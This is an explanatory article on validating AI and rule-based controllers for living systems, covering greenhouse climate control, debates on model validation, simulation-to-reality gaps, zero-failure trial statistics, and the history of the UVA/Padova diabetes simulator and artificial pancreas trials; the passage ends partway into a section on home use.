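# Validating AI controllers for living systems that cannot be fully simulated

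## Why control of a living system is hard to test

A controller is a system that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses actions that change what it measures. Engineers have built controllers for machines for more than two centuries, and some controllers now act on living things, including pumps that dose insulin to people with diabetes, software that heats and waters greenhouse crops, and formulas that set catch limits for tuna. In the newer ones, machine learning supplies part or all of the decision rule. Several of those used longest in practice follow a fixed formula that people wrote and agreed on.

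No simulator fully captures a body, a crop or a fish stock, and a trial on the real system takes months or years. Validation means gathering evidence that a model or controller is good enough for a stated use. For living systems, it has to combine several kinds of evidence, each of them incomplete.

### Controllers, policies and simulators

Greenhouse heating is a basic example of what engineers call a closed loop, in which each action changes the measurement that determines the next action. A grower chooses a temperature, say 18 °C. When the air falls below it, a climate computer sends hot water through the pipes. The air warms, the sensor registers the change, and the computer cuts the heat. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) describes Dutch greenhouse compartments where the climate computer acted on its settings every five minutes.

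A harder decision sits above that loop: what temperature the crop needs today, given its age, the weather and the price of energy. A rule that answers such questions is a policy, the rule by which a controller turns what it observes into an action. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, fit farm decisions into the standard mathematical form. The sensor readings at time t make up a state, the settings of heaters, vents and valves make up an action, and a reward r scores the result, for instance by yield minus cost. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The value of a policy π is then the total reward it can expect,

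J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, which can take place in a simulator, in the world or in past records.

A simulator is a computer model that predicts how the controlled system responds to actions. It is used in place of the true transition function, which nobody knows for a crop. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular system, such as a specific greenhouse or patient, that is kept up to date with measurements from that system. These updates keep the twin close to the real system but don't remove the model's simplifications. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of digital twins used to train AI, warns that simulation environments often rest on idealised assumptions that ignore seemingly minor factors such as noise and sensor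 delay.

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and in the real system, or |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this gap from the mismatch between the simulated and real environments. A policy can do well in reality despite errors in its simulator, as long as its success does not depend on those errors. For example, drones that learned to race in simulation have beaten human champions. But a drone team can crash, adjust and fly again the same afternoon, while a grower of dwarf tomatoes waits about eleven weeks for one result. Liu and colleagues point out that slow growth makes data scarce and that the effect of a heating decision on yield may not show for months.

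### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

The earth sciences produced the best-known argument that comparison with data can never settle whether such a simulator is right. In the early 1990s, American agencies wanted assurance about computer models of groundwater and rock at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) answered in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that verifying a model means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Groundwater is an open system, meaning that it is exposed to influences that are not all known, measured or controlled. Oreskes and her colleagues expected the same to be true of many biological models.

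They point out that, besides its core equations, a model needs estimated input values and assumptions about how the instruments work and which processes are small enough to ignore. If a prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell which of these is at fault. A successful prediction is in one way harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other undetected. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If I stay at home whenever it rains, my being at home does not prove that it is raining. Successful predictions do help confirm a model, more so as they grow in number and variety, but confirmation remains "inherently partial".

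Oreskes and colleagues were equally doubtful about the common practice of tuning a model on one part of a record and checking it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the check, so the modeller tunes it again, and the second part of the record becomes tuning data too. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists compared a model's forecast with what later happened. Five cases are few, but none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Such failures typically came from a wrong conception of the system or from a change the modellers had not foreseen, such as a change in climate. Several models had relied on records too short to show the range of natural conditions, and anyone who tunes a crop model on three or four seasons runs the same risk.

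Ecologists disagreed on how to handle this. Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and others thought a model could only be invalidated.

The philosopher of science Parker (2020) gave the most useful reply to the 1994 argument in *Model Evaluation*. Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks the argument is about the wrong claim. Modellers simplify on purpose and already know their model is false in places, so there is little point in asking whether data confirm it. They can instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method, the circumstances and the system the model represents. For example, a storm-surge model is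 adequate for predicting whether the water will pass a set danger level in the next 48 hours if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it in their usual way, would very likely get that prediction right, even if the model is wrong about much else.

A greenhouse simulator's purpose might be to rank two heating policies correctly by profit, for one tomato variety, in one type of greenhouse, in winter, and one can test whether it does. Oreskes and colleagues had already responded to an early form of this reply, from modellers who wanted their work to be adequate for compliance with federal regulations. They objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also questioned the suggestion that modellers relax a performance criterion that the data cannot meet, asking, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?" The objection is fair, but it applies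 more to purposes that modellers choose late and for themselves than to the idea of testing for a purpose. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) raises a newer difficulty from microbiome research, where different people generate and use the data, which can stop adequacy for purpose from working as a test. A hospital that buys a controller trained on another organisation's simulator may face a similar difficulty.

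Parker's view still requires evidence that a model is adequate. The direct test is to try the model in a sample of the uses that matter and count the successes, but for a crop or a fish stock, collecting that sample takes years. Where direct testing is undesirable or impossible, Parker allows indirect tests in other places or conditions, whose weight depends on how closely they resemble the intended use.

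### Four sources of error

A simulator of a living system can mislead in at least four ways. More data can fix only some of these problems, so it helps to know which one is present.

The simplest error is a wrong parameter. The equations have the right form, but one of their numbers is wrong, such as the rate at which a tomato variety turns light into fruit. A policy trained on the wrong number will tend to overshoot or undershoot, and better measurements will usually correct the number.

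A missing process is harder to fix because there is no parameter to correct. If a greenhouse simulator contains no whiteflies, no setting of its parameters will produce whitefly damage. Tuning can also hide the omission. A modeller who fits the simulator to a crop that had pests may get a good match by lowering the growth rate, so that the two errors cancel, as Oreskes and colleagues described. The simulator will then no longer match a crop that has no pests or more of them.

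The model includes some variables that no sensor can measure. In the 2024 greenhouse trial, the overhead camera captured little of the fruit on the lower trusses, so the algorithms had to choose a harvest date without ripeness data for much of the crop. The danger is that a simulator can give the policy an exact ripeness value during training that no instrument will provide later.

Finally, living systems change over time. Patients gain weight or fall ill, pests become resistant, and a fish stock's food supply changes with ocean conditions. A simulator that was accurate last year may therefore be wrong now, even if nobody made a mistake. Machines change too, and Aljalbout and colleagues list wear among the effects that robot simulators usually leave out, but an engineer can replace a worn joint with a new one of the same specification.

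*Physical AI* (2026), a work on robotics, also describes a scoring error, in which a simulator may count an episode as a success when the same result would fail in reality. A greenhouse score has this weakness if it counts fruit weight but ignores whether the plants can stand up.

### What feedback repairs and what optimisation finds

Small errors in a model often do no harm, because feedback removes their effect. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, explains that a controller can keep a system on target even when the system's parameters change, by measuring the difference between actual and desired values and correcting for it.

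A thermometer lets a controller correct for errors in its model, up to a limit. Suppose a unit of heat warms a greenhouse by 0.8 °C, the effect in the controller's model is 1 °C, and the grower wants the air 10 °C warmer than outside. Without a thermometer, the controller supplies 10 units and the air stays 2 °C too cold. With one, it measures the shortfall and adds 2 units, which reduces the shortfall to 0.4 °C, and the next correction reduces it to 0.08 °C. If k is the true effect of a unit of heat and m is the effect in the model, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − k/m. The error shrinks toward zero as long as k is less than twice m. If k is more than twice m, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the temperature swings grow.

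Delay reduces this tolerance. If each reading arrives one step late, the limit drops from k = 2m to k = m. With two steps of delay, it drops to about 0.62m, so even a perfect model produces growing swings. Engineers respond by making gentler corrections, which makes the controller slower. Living systems have many such delays. Feedback also works only on quantities measured while there is still time to act, and yield is measured once, at harvest.

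This helps explain why *Physical AI* can state, apparently to the contrary, that a closed loop amplifies any kind of gap. An error in air temperature shows up on the thermometer and the controller corrects it, but an error about root health may go undetected. The undetected error changes the controller's actions, which push the crop into a condition that the training runs did not cover, where the simulator may be less accurate.

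Optimising a policy on a model also tends to select policies whose scores overstate their real performance. Suppose a simulator scores three equally good policies, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1. The best score will exceed the truth by 0.85 on average. With a thousand policies, the excess is about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment for this reason. RL selects more strongly, since each round of training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well in the round before. If the simulated tomatoes never catch a fungus in damp air, training will favour keeping the vents shut to save heat. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can arise in any search that selects policies by their simulated scores.

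*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this idea exactly. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π scores higher than π′ in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that, when the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, no simulator can fail to tell some policies apart without also ranking some pair backwards. Apart from trivial cases in which all policies score the same, the model either ranks every pair as reality does or ranks some pair backwards. Roughly, if some small adjustment raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair; if no small adjustment does this, the two rankings are identical. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this problem.

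That a reversed pair exists does not mean that training will find it or that the loss will be large, and the proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. The paper also gives a condition under which large reversals cannot happen. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both rankings if

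1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where the left-hand side is, roughly, the number of steps ahead that count. Suppose that a grower makes 100 daily decisions and will tolerate a reversal of 1 point out of a possible 100. The guarantee then requires δ below 1 in 10,000, far beyond what anyone knows about a plant's next day. Worse simulators may still rank policies well enough, but this theorem will not vouch for them.

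There is also some reassuring evidence. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards for a trained policy on a standard benchmark, a simulated two-link pendulum that the software has to swing upright. The comparison covered three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the differences were small because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which fits the formula above. A crop controller can replan every day, but it has less room to plan over short periods because the decisions that matter require looking ahead to the harvest.

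### The arithmetic of slow trials

If simulators cannot settle the matter, the obvious alternative is to run the controller on the real system and count failures. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

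p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

Six greenhouse crops without a loss are too few for the shortcut, which would give 50%. The exact formula gives 39%. A controller that ruins 39% of its crops would still grow six in a row without a loss about one time in twenty. The table shows how long better assurance takes with six compartments and 79 days per crop (the length of the 2024 trial), if the grower replants on the day of each harvest.

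| Upper bound wanted on the loss rate | Clean crops needed | Time with six compartments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39% | 6 | 79 days |
| 1% | 299 | about 11 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 108 years |

The last row also assumes that no crop is lost. A single loss raises the requirement for the 0.1% bound to roughly 4,700 crops and 170 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, where they found that showing statistically that such software is reliable enough would take an impractical amount of testing.

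Even these figures are optimistic. The formula treats the six crops as independent, but compartments in one building share the weather, the staff and the supply of young plants, and if they run the same controller, they share its faults. In the extreme case where all six would fail together or not at all, they count as one trial, and the bound is 95%. The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but over a century growers would change varieties, new pests would arrive and the climate would warm. The controller would change too, and strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero after a substantial software update.

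One way to lower the upper bound on the failure rate is to count evidence from elsewhere. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue for using prior information in calculations of this kind. If simulations and earlier crops are together worth 60 clean trials, the bound is 4.9% before the new controller is tested and 4.4% after it has grown six clean crops. Nearly all of the assurance then comes from the earlier evidence, so it depends on whether that evidence deserves to count as 60 trials, six or none.

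Developers, regulators and resource managers have drawn on five kinds of evidence:

- Simulation, which allows thousands of runs but carries over the simulator's errors. In insulin dosing, simulated patients have taken the place of animals.
- Past records, from which analysts estimate how a new policy would have performed although other people or rules made the decisions.
- Small real trials, often a handful of compartments or fields for one season.
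- Randomised trials, in which chance decides who or what gets the new controller.
- Monitoring in use, which can pick up changes that came after every earlier test.

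## Insulin dosing: a simulated patient population accepted in place of animals

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and reduces the liver's glucose production. People with the disease must take insulin for the rest of their lives. Many wear a pump that infuses it under the skin and a sensor that estimates their glucose every few minutes. An artificial pancreas adds a controller that uses the sensor's readings to set the pump's dose.

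The controller's sensor sits in the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind the blood, and its errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. Infused insulin takes time to reach the blood and longer to act, and the pump cannot remove it once delivered. Meals and exercise change glucose quickly, and the wearer may not tell the controller about them. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (about 4 to 10 mmol/L). Years above this range damage the eyes, kidneys and heart, but a deep low can kill within hours because the brain stores only a few minutes' supply of glucose. A simulator for testing these controllers therefore needs to be most accurate when glucose is low, which is where the first version of the best-known simulator was weakest.

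### From 204 healthy people to 300 virtual patients

Regulators used to require animal tests before anyone tried an insulin controller on people. *In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) reports that the device company Medtronic tested its system on eight dogs and then on ten people. If none of the eight dog trials failed, the formula for zero failures gives an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate in dogs. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova argued that a large simulated population would reveal more about differences between patients, and they built the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator.

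The model follows a meal through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut, which releases glucose into the blood at a rate Ra. From there the glucose moves between two pools. Gp is the amount in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and Gt is the amount in slower tissues such as muscle. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the balance for each pool:

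dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

EGP is the glucose that the liver and kidneys produce. Uii is the glucose that the brain and red blood cells use at a steady rate, and Uid is the uptake that depends on insulin. E is the glucose lost in urine when blood glucose is very high. The k terms represent glucose moving between the pools.

Insulin has its own compartments: two under the skin, for two forms of the hormone, then the blood and the liver. It affects glucose through delayed signals that lower EGP and raise Uid. For the liver, the equation is

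EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·XL,

where XL is the delayed insulin signal and kp3 sets how strongly one person's liver responds to it. The first version had 13 differential equations and 26 free parameters.

The simulator also includes models of the insulin pump and the glucose sensor. The pump model delivers insulin in discrete steps, as real pumps do. The sensor model adds the lag between blood and tissue fluid, a calibration error, and noise in which each error depends on earlier ones. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) compared the simulated sensor's errors with those of 56 real sensors on 28 patients. About 68% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL.

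The patient data came from an unrelated study of "youth pills" in elderly people, in which researchers gave 204 people without diabetes a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while infusing two other labelled forms into their veins. The labels let the researchers estimate separately how much glucose came from the meal, how much the body produced and how much the tissues took up. Blood glucose concentrations alone could not have separated these, because a model with fast absorption and strong uptake can produce the same glucose curve as one with slow absorption and weak uptake. Oreskes and colleagues described the same problem of cancelling errors in groundwater models.

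Fitting the model to each volunteer produced 204 lists of parameter values. The developers used these to calculate the average of each parameter and a covariance matrix, which records how the parameters vary together. A virtual patient is a new list drawn at random from this distribution. To represent type 1 diabetes, the developers replaced the body's insulin secretion with the pump. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the developers also shifted some averages, such as the body's glucose production, but kept the covariance matrix from the healthy volunteers. They then made children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive than adults. This produced 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The differences among them rested partly on the assumption that people with diabetes vary in the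 same way as people without it.

Earlier diabetes simulators mostly modeled one average patient, which is of little use for testing safety. In the 2008 population, one unit of insulin covered 10.5 g of carbohydrate in the average adult, but between 4.6 g and 21.1 g in individual adults. For a meal with 75 g of carbohydrate, the average adult would need 7.1 units, the most sensitive 3.6, and the least sensitive 16.3. A controller tuned to the average would therefore give the most sensitive adult about twice the insulin they need.

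A simulated population also allows tests that no ethics committee would permit on real patients. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated an insulin pump that jams and empties its whole 300-unit reservoir at full speed. Blood glucose in a patient highly sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. In a very insensitive patient, this took more than two hours.

### What the FDA accepted

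On 18 January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of artificial pancreas controllers. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) reports that the first approval of a human trial based entirely on simulation came on 17 April, for Virginia, and the second on 20 May, for Padova. The University of Virginia (2008) said the simulator cut several years of development to six months.

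Kovatchev and colleagues, who had built the simulator, wrote that the FDA had accepted it for certain types of preclinical experiment and that it was premature to speak of an FDA approval label. They added that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a replacement. Dalla Man and colleagues report that the FDA accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only. Users could simulate a whole day of meals, but the results would not be realistic because the virtual patients' parameters did not change with the time of day.

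The supporting evidence in 2008 was also thin. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the simulator reproduced the spread of correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose), the glucose traces of children in a clinical study, and the traces of adults in whom Virginia researchers had induced moderate lows. They give no figures for how closely it matched. Visentin, who later worked on the simulator at Padova, wrote that nobody had validated it against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes. The two accounts are compatible if these checks showed only that the simulated population could produce realistic-looking traces.

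Developers soon began sending their controllers to the Jaeb Center, a research organisation that held a full copy of the simulator, and the results went to the FDA. Between March 2008 and August 2014, the centre evaluated 140 controller versions from about 16 projects, or nearly nine per project. Having an outside organisation run the tests is a safeguard. But a team that revises its controller after each result is also tuning it to these virtual patients, and the best of nine scores is likely to overstate the controller's performance, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave.

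### The missing lows

The detailed comparison with real patients came after the 2013 revision. Visentin took records from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes in Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Each had spent two 22-hour periods in hospital, one with their usual pump settings and one with a controller, and had eaten dinner and breakfast both times. That gave 96 glucose traces after meals. For each trace, Visentin gave the same meal and the same insulin to all 100 virtual adults and picked the one whose glucose fitted best, as measured by

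FIT = 1 − √[Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − mean)²].

An error grid, which clinicians use to judge glucose sensors, then classified each simulated reading as accurate, a harmless error or a dangerous error, based on the glucose level and its rate of change. In the table, accurate readings and harmless errors both count as agreement.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
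| Agreement when glucose was low | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Agreement when glucose was in range | – | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Agreement when glucose was high | – | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Low-glucose events | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| High-glucose events | 72 | 61 | 67 |

The 2008 version matched real patients almost perfectly except at low blood glucose, where an error could kill. It produced about half the real number of lows, even though the test was generous. Visentin could choose from 100 virtual adults and still found no good match for most of the low readings. Of the 140 controller evaluations, the 130 done before 2013 must have used this version, so those controllers probably looked safer than they were. Kovatchev and colleagues thought their simulated sensor errors were larger than patients would meet in a supervised hospital trial, which would have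 biased the results the other way. Nobody seems to have measured whether the two biases balanced.

The fault was a missing process, in the sense used in the previous section. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect on glucose uptake paradoxically grows stronger once glucose falls below a certain level, but the 2008 equations left this out. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect by a factor that rises as glucose falls, until glucose reaches 60 mg/dL. It also adds glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels drop. Many people lose this defence over years of diabetes, so the developers gave each virtual patient a duration of disease and weakened the glucagon response to match.

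Dalla Man and colleagues tested the new insulin term on data from 32 patients in whom researchers had lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simpler model containing the term to the data down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. As they expected, the model predicted lower glucose than the patients had, because it left out glucagon's role in raising low glucose. This result only weakly supports the term, since one that exaggerated insulin's effect would have produced the same gap.

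The 2013 version also screens out implausible virtual patients. For example, it rejects those whose glucose would settle below 300 mg/dL without insulin, and those whose combination of parameters is among the most unusual 5% or so. The screen may remove a few rare patients who could exist, and rare patients are the most important to include in a safety test.

The revised version also has faults. Its virtual patients had fewer lows than the real ones but spent 50% more time below 70 mg/dL. For a safety test, overestimating that time is better than underestimating it. The carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin also differed by 67% on average between a patient and their best virtual match. Visentin attributes part of this difference to virtual patients using an ideal dose, which many real patients do not. More seriously, no single virtual adult could match both dinner and breakfast for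 the same patient. The comparison shows that the population contains someone who responds like each patient after one meal, which is enough for testing a controller on a varied population, but it does not show that the simulator can predict how a particular patient's glucose will change next.

A related method from Virginia, which simulates how changed insulin treatment would have affected patients, has also had difficulty with low glucose. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* tested the method by reproducing a randomised trial. For one type of controller, simulated time in the target range was 84.9%, compared with 84.3% in the trial. Of five measures, only time below range failed the equivalence test, although an index of the risk of low glucose passed.

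### From one meal to one day

The trouble with matching dinner and breakfast suggested that something changes during the day. Visentin next fitted the 2013 model to 141 traces, each about 20 hours long, from 47 patients at six European centres. The model could follow the traces only if digestion speed and insulin sensitivity could differ between meals. With that freedom, it explained 96% of the variation in glucose on average. But a model should fit closely when its parameters are adjusted to each trace, so this result shows that the equations are flexible enough to match the data and gives little evidence of how well they predict glucose.

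Visentin built the variation into the simulator using a Mayo Clinic study in which 20 patients ate identical 50 g carbohydrate meals at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Sensitivity to insulin was lowest at breakfast on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin labelled each patient's sensitivity at each meal as high or low, which gave seven daily patterns. The most common, with six patients, was low at breakfast and lunch and high at dinner. Each virtual patient received one of these patterns at random, in proportion to how often it occurred among the 20 patients. "Low" was set at 40% of "high", with some random variation from day to day.

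Two of the seven patterns are each based on a single patient, and Visentin acknowledges that the small sample affected the cutoff between high and low. When the 100 virtual adults ate the Mayo meals, their glucose was highest after breakfast, as in the real patients. But their breakfast peak was smaller (109 mg/dL above the starting level, compared with 136 in the real patients) and came 44 minutes later. Visentin attributes this to the virtual adults' greater sensitivity to insulin. Lower, later peaks are easier to control, so a controller may do better on these simulated meals than on real ones.

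A later version, described by Visentin, Schiavon and Vettor in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, added new models of sensor error and the rise in glucose that many people have towards morning. The developers then extended the simulator's stated range of validity from a single meal to a single day. Many trials last weeks or months, and users who simulate them must decide for themselves how patients change over that time. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller*, for example, multiplies each patient's sensitivity by random noise every day and, in a harder test, also shifts it by up to 30%.

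### Exercise, illness and ordinary meals

*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator does not model exercise, which can change glucose quickly. The 47 patients in the European study did half an hour of moderate exercise on their second afternoon, and Visentin had to leave out those data. In *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, Resalat and colleagues (2019) used data from 20 patients with type 1 diabetes to build another virtual population that includes exercise. A developer whose controller must handle exercise could test it on both populations, and a difference between the results would be informative.

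Simulations usually model illness using guessed values. For simulations lasting several months, *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* gave healthy virtual patients a 5% chance of falling ill for up to five days, during which their sensitivity to insulin rose or fell sharply with equal probability. This can test whether a controller can handle a sudden change, but not how often real illness would make it fail, because nobody estimated the size or frequency of the change from patients. Stress is also missing because the equations include glucagon but not adrenaline or cortisol, two hormones through which stress raises glucose.

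Food is also simpler in the simulator than in life. The original 204 volunteers ate a test meal with Jell-O, whose sugar enters the blood quickly. In the European study, breakfast behaved much like that meal, but lunch and dinner left the stomach more slowly. If a controller doses for a fast meal when the patient has eaten a slow one, blood sugar can fall too low and later rise too high.

The developers did extend the model to include people's habits, which also matter. When the FDA considered whether patients could dose insulin using Dexcom G5 sensor readings without a confirming finger-prick test, researchers combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as how often someone tests and which alarms they set. They simulated all 20,000 combinations, then another 20,000 for people who do not notice when their glucose is low. Viceconti and colleagues argue that a clinical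 trial large enough to capture the rare, very inaccurate sensors would have been almost impossible. The FDA approved this use in 2016.

### Judging a model by its context of use

The FDA had no general method for judging such evidence in 2008. It published one in November 2023, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which was still current in April 2026. In the 2021 draft, the agency complained that submissions "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible" for their use (reported in Lenz 2022, an article of the same title). The guidance draws on V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for the verification and validation of medical device models.

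Under V&V 40, a developer starts with the question of interest, the decision the model will help someone make. In April 2008, the question was whether a particular controller was safe enough to try on a few people under medical supervision. The developer then states the context of use, which covers what the model will contribute to the answer, for which patients and conditions, and alongside what other evidence. For the Virginia trial, the simulator had to produce glucose traces for a varied population, with a modelled sensor and pump, in place of animal tests. Context of use plays the same role as "type of use" in Parker's account of adequacy for purpose. If the same controller is to run for a month at home, the context changes, and the developer has to argue for the model's credibility again.

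Model risk combines how much a decision depends on the model with how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. In April 2008, the decision depended almost entirely on the simulator, because the controller had not been tested in animals. Close supervision limited the consequences. In the later study of 24 patients, for instance, staff drew blood every half hour after meals, and every 15 minutes if low blood glucose was likely. The consequences are worse at home, where a patient's glucose may fall too low during sleep, but a developer who has already run supervised trials depends less on the simulator.

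The last step is to gather evidence in proportion to that risk and about the output the decision depends on. For insulin controllers, that output is low glucose. A reviewer following the guidance would give little weight to the 2008 version's 99.8% agreement within the target range, and would have reason to ask for the low-glucose comparison before the first trial instead of years after it. The FDA's decision still looks reasonable for its original context, since the simulator replaced a few dogs and the people in the first trials had doctors nearby. The same evidence would not have justified letting them use the controller at home.

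The guidance covers models built from physics or known mechanisms, including this simulator. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence notes in *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A company that tests a learned controller on the UVA/Padova equations can use the framework to defend the simulator. If it replaces the equations with a neural network trained to imitate patients, it needs another way to defend the simulator.

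*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a controller, trained partly by RL, on Simglucose, an open-source rewrite of the UVA/Padova simulator. The study used 20 of Simglucose's 30 virtual patients. The paper describes the UVA/Padova simulator as approved by the FDA, but the agency accepted the original software and its 300 patients for one context of use, a single kind of preclinical test. That acceptance does not extend to results from Simglucose. Under V&V 40, someone would first have to verify that the new code solves the same equations correctly, and then show that ten adults and ten children are varied enough for the decision at hand.

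## Insulin dosing: human trials and use after approval

Good results on simulated patients allowed a developer to begin supervised trials on real ones. One line of controllers from the University of Virginia became Control-IQ, a commercial system that more than 100,000 people had started using by 2021. The process took almost twelve years, with trials moving from hospitals to hotels, children's camps and homes. This was a staged rollout, in which developers expand a controller's use or authority in steps, taking each step only if evidence from the last one supports it.

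### Hospitals, hotels and a ski slope

*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018), a review by the head of the Virginia group, reports that several groups tested early controllers on hospital patients between 2008 and 2012. The stays were short. In the study that Visentin later used to check the simulator, patients spent 22 hours on a controller. Such studies showed how a controller worked with a real sensor, pump and body, but little about how it would work in ordinary life. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes another group's 32-hour hospital tests on ten people, and notes that hourly blood tests and a room built around a bed made the patients sedentary. That group had also started with the UVA/Padova simulator. It found the simulator useful for satisfying regulators but not for tuning, because the patients of most interest were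 the extreme ones for whom the controller failed.

In October 2011, two patients, one in Padova and one in Montpellier, tried a wearable artificial pancreas outside hospital. *Pilot Studies of Wearable Outpatient Artificial Pancreas* reports that they stayed in hotels within a kilometre of an emergency room. The controller ran on the Diabetes Assistant, a smartphone platform from Virginia. The system first gave each patient's usual doses, and then the controller took over.

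In a randomised trial that followed, 18 adults ate in restaurants and slept in hotels under remote monitoring. The trial compared each person's results over 40 hours on the controller with their results on an ordinary pump and sensor. Thabit and Hovorka (2016), in *Coming of age*, report that an index of the risk of low glucose fell from 1.12 to 0.64. But time in the target range also fell, from 70.7% to 66.1%, and average glucose rose. Cobelli, Del Favero and colleagues (2014), in *Safety of Outpatient Closed-Loop Control*, suggest that the controller may have overemphasised avoiding lows. A controller that withholds too much insulin will look safe in any test that counts only lows, so the comparison with ordinary treatment was essential. In a later five-night study, ten adults did better on the controller in both primary outcomes. They spent 54.5% of the night between 80 and 140 mg/dL,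 against 32.2% with an ordinary pump and sensor, and woke with lower glucose.

Trials at camps tested the system in children and during physical activity. Kovatchev writes that three summer-camp trials confirmed the system's efficacy in children, but the figures in Thabit and Hovorka's review are more mixed. In the overnight trial, 20 children and adolescents had glucose in the target range 62% of the time with the controller and 55% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but they spent significantly less time with low glucose when using the controller. At a ski camp, children and adolescents used a controller while skiing five hours a day for five days. The simulator does not model exercise, so only such a trial could show whether the controller was safe during skiing. By 2018, more than 300 patients had used the phone-based system in 20 trials.

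### Six months at home

Home use exposes a controller to much larger swings in insulin needs than a short hotel stay is likely to. Thabit and Hovorka report that the insulin a person requires varies by about 30% overnight on average, but can range from a third to three times the planned amount, even without illness.

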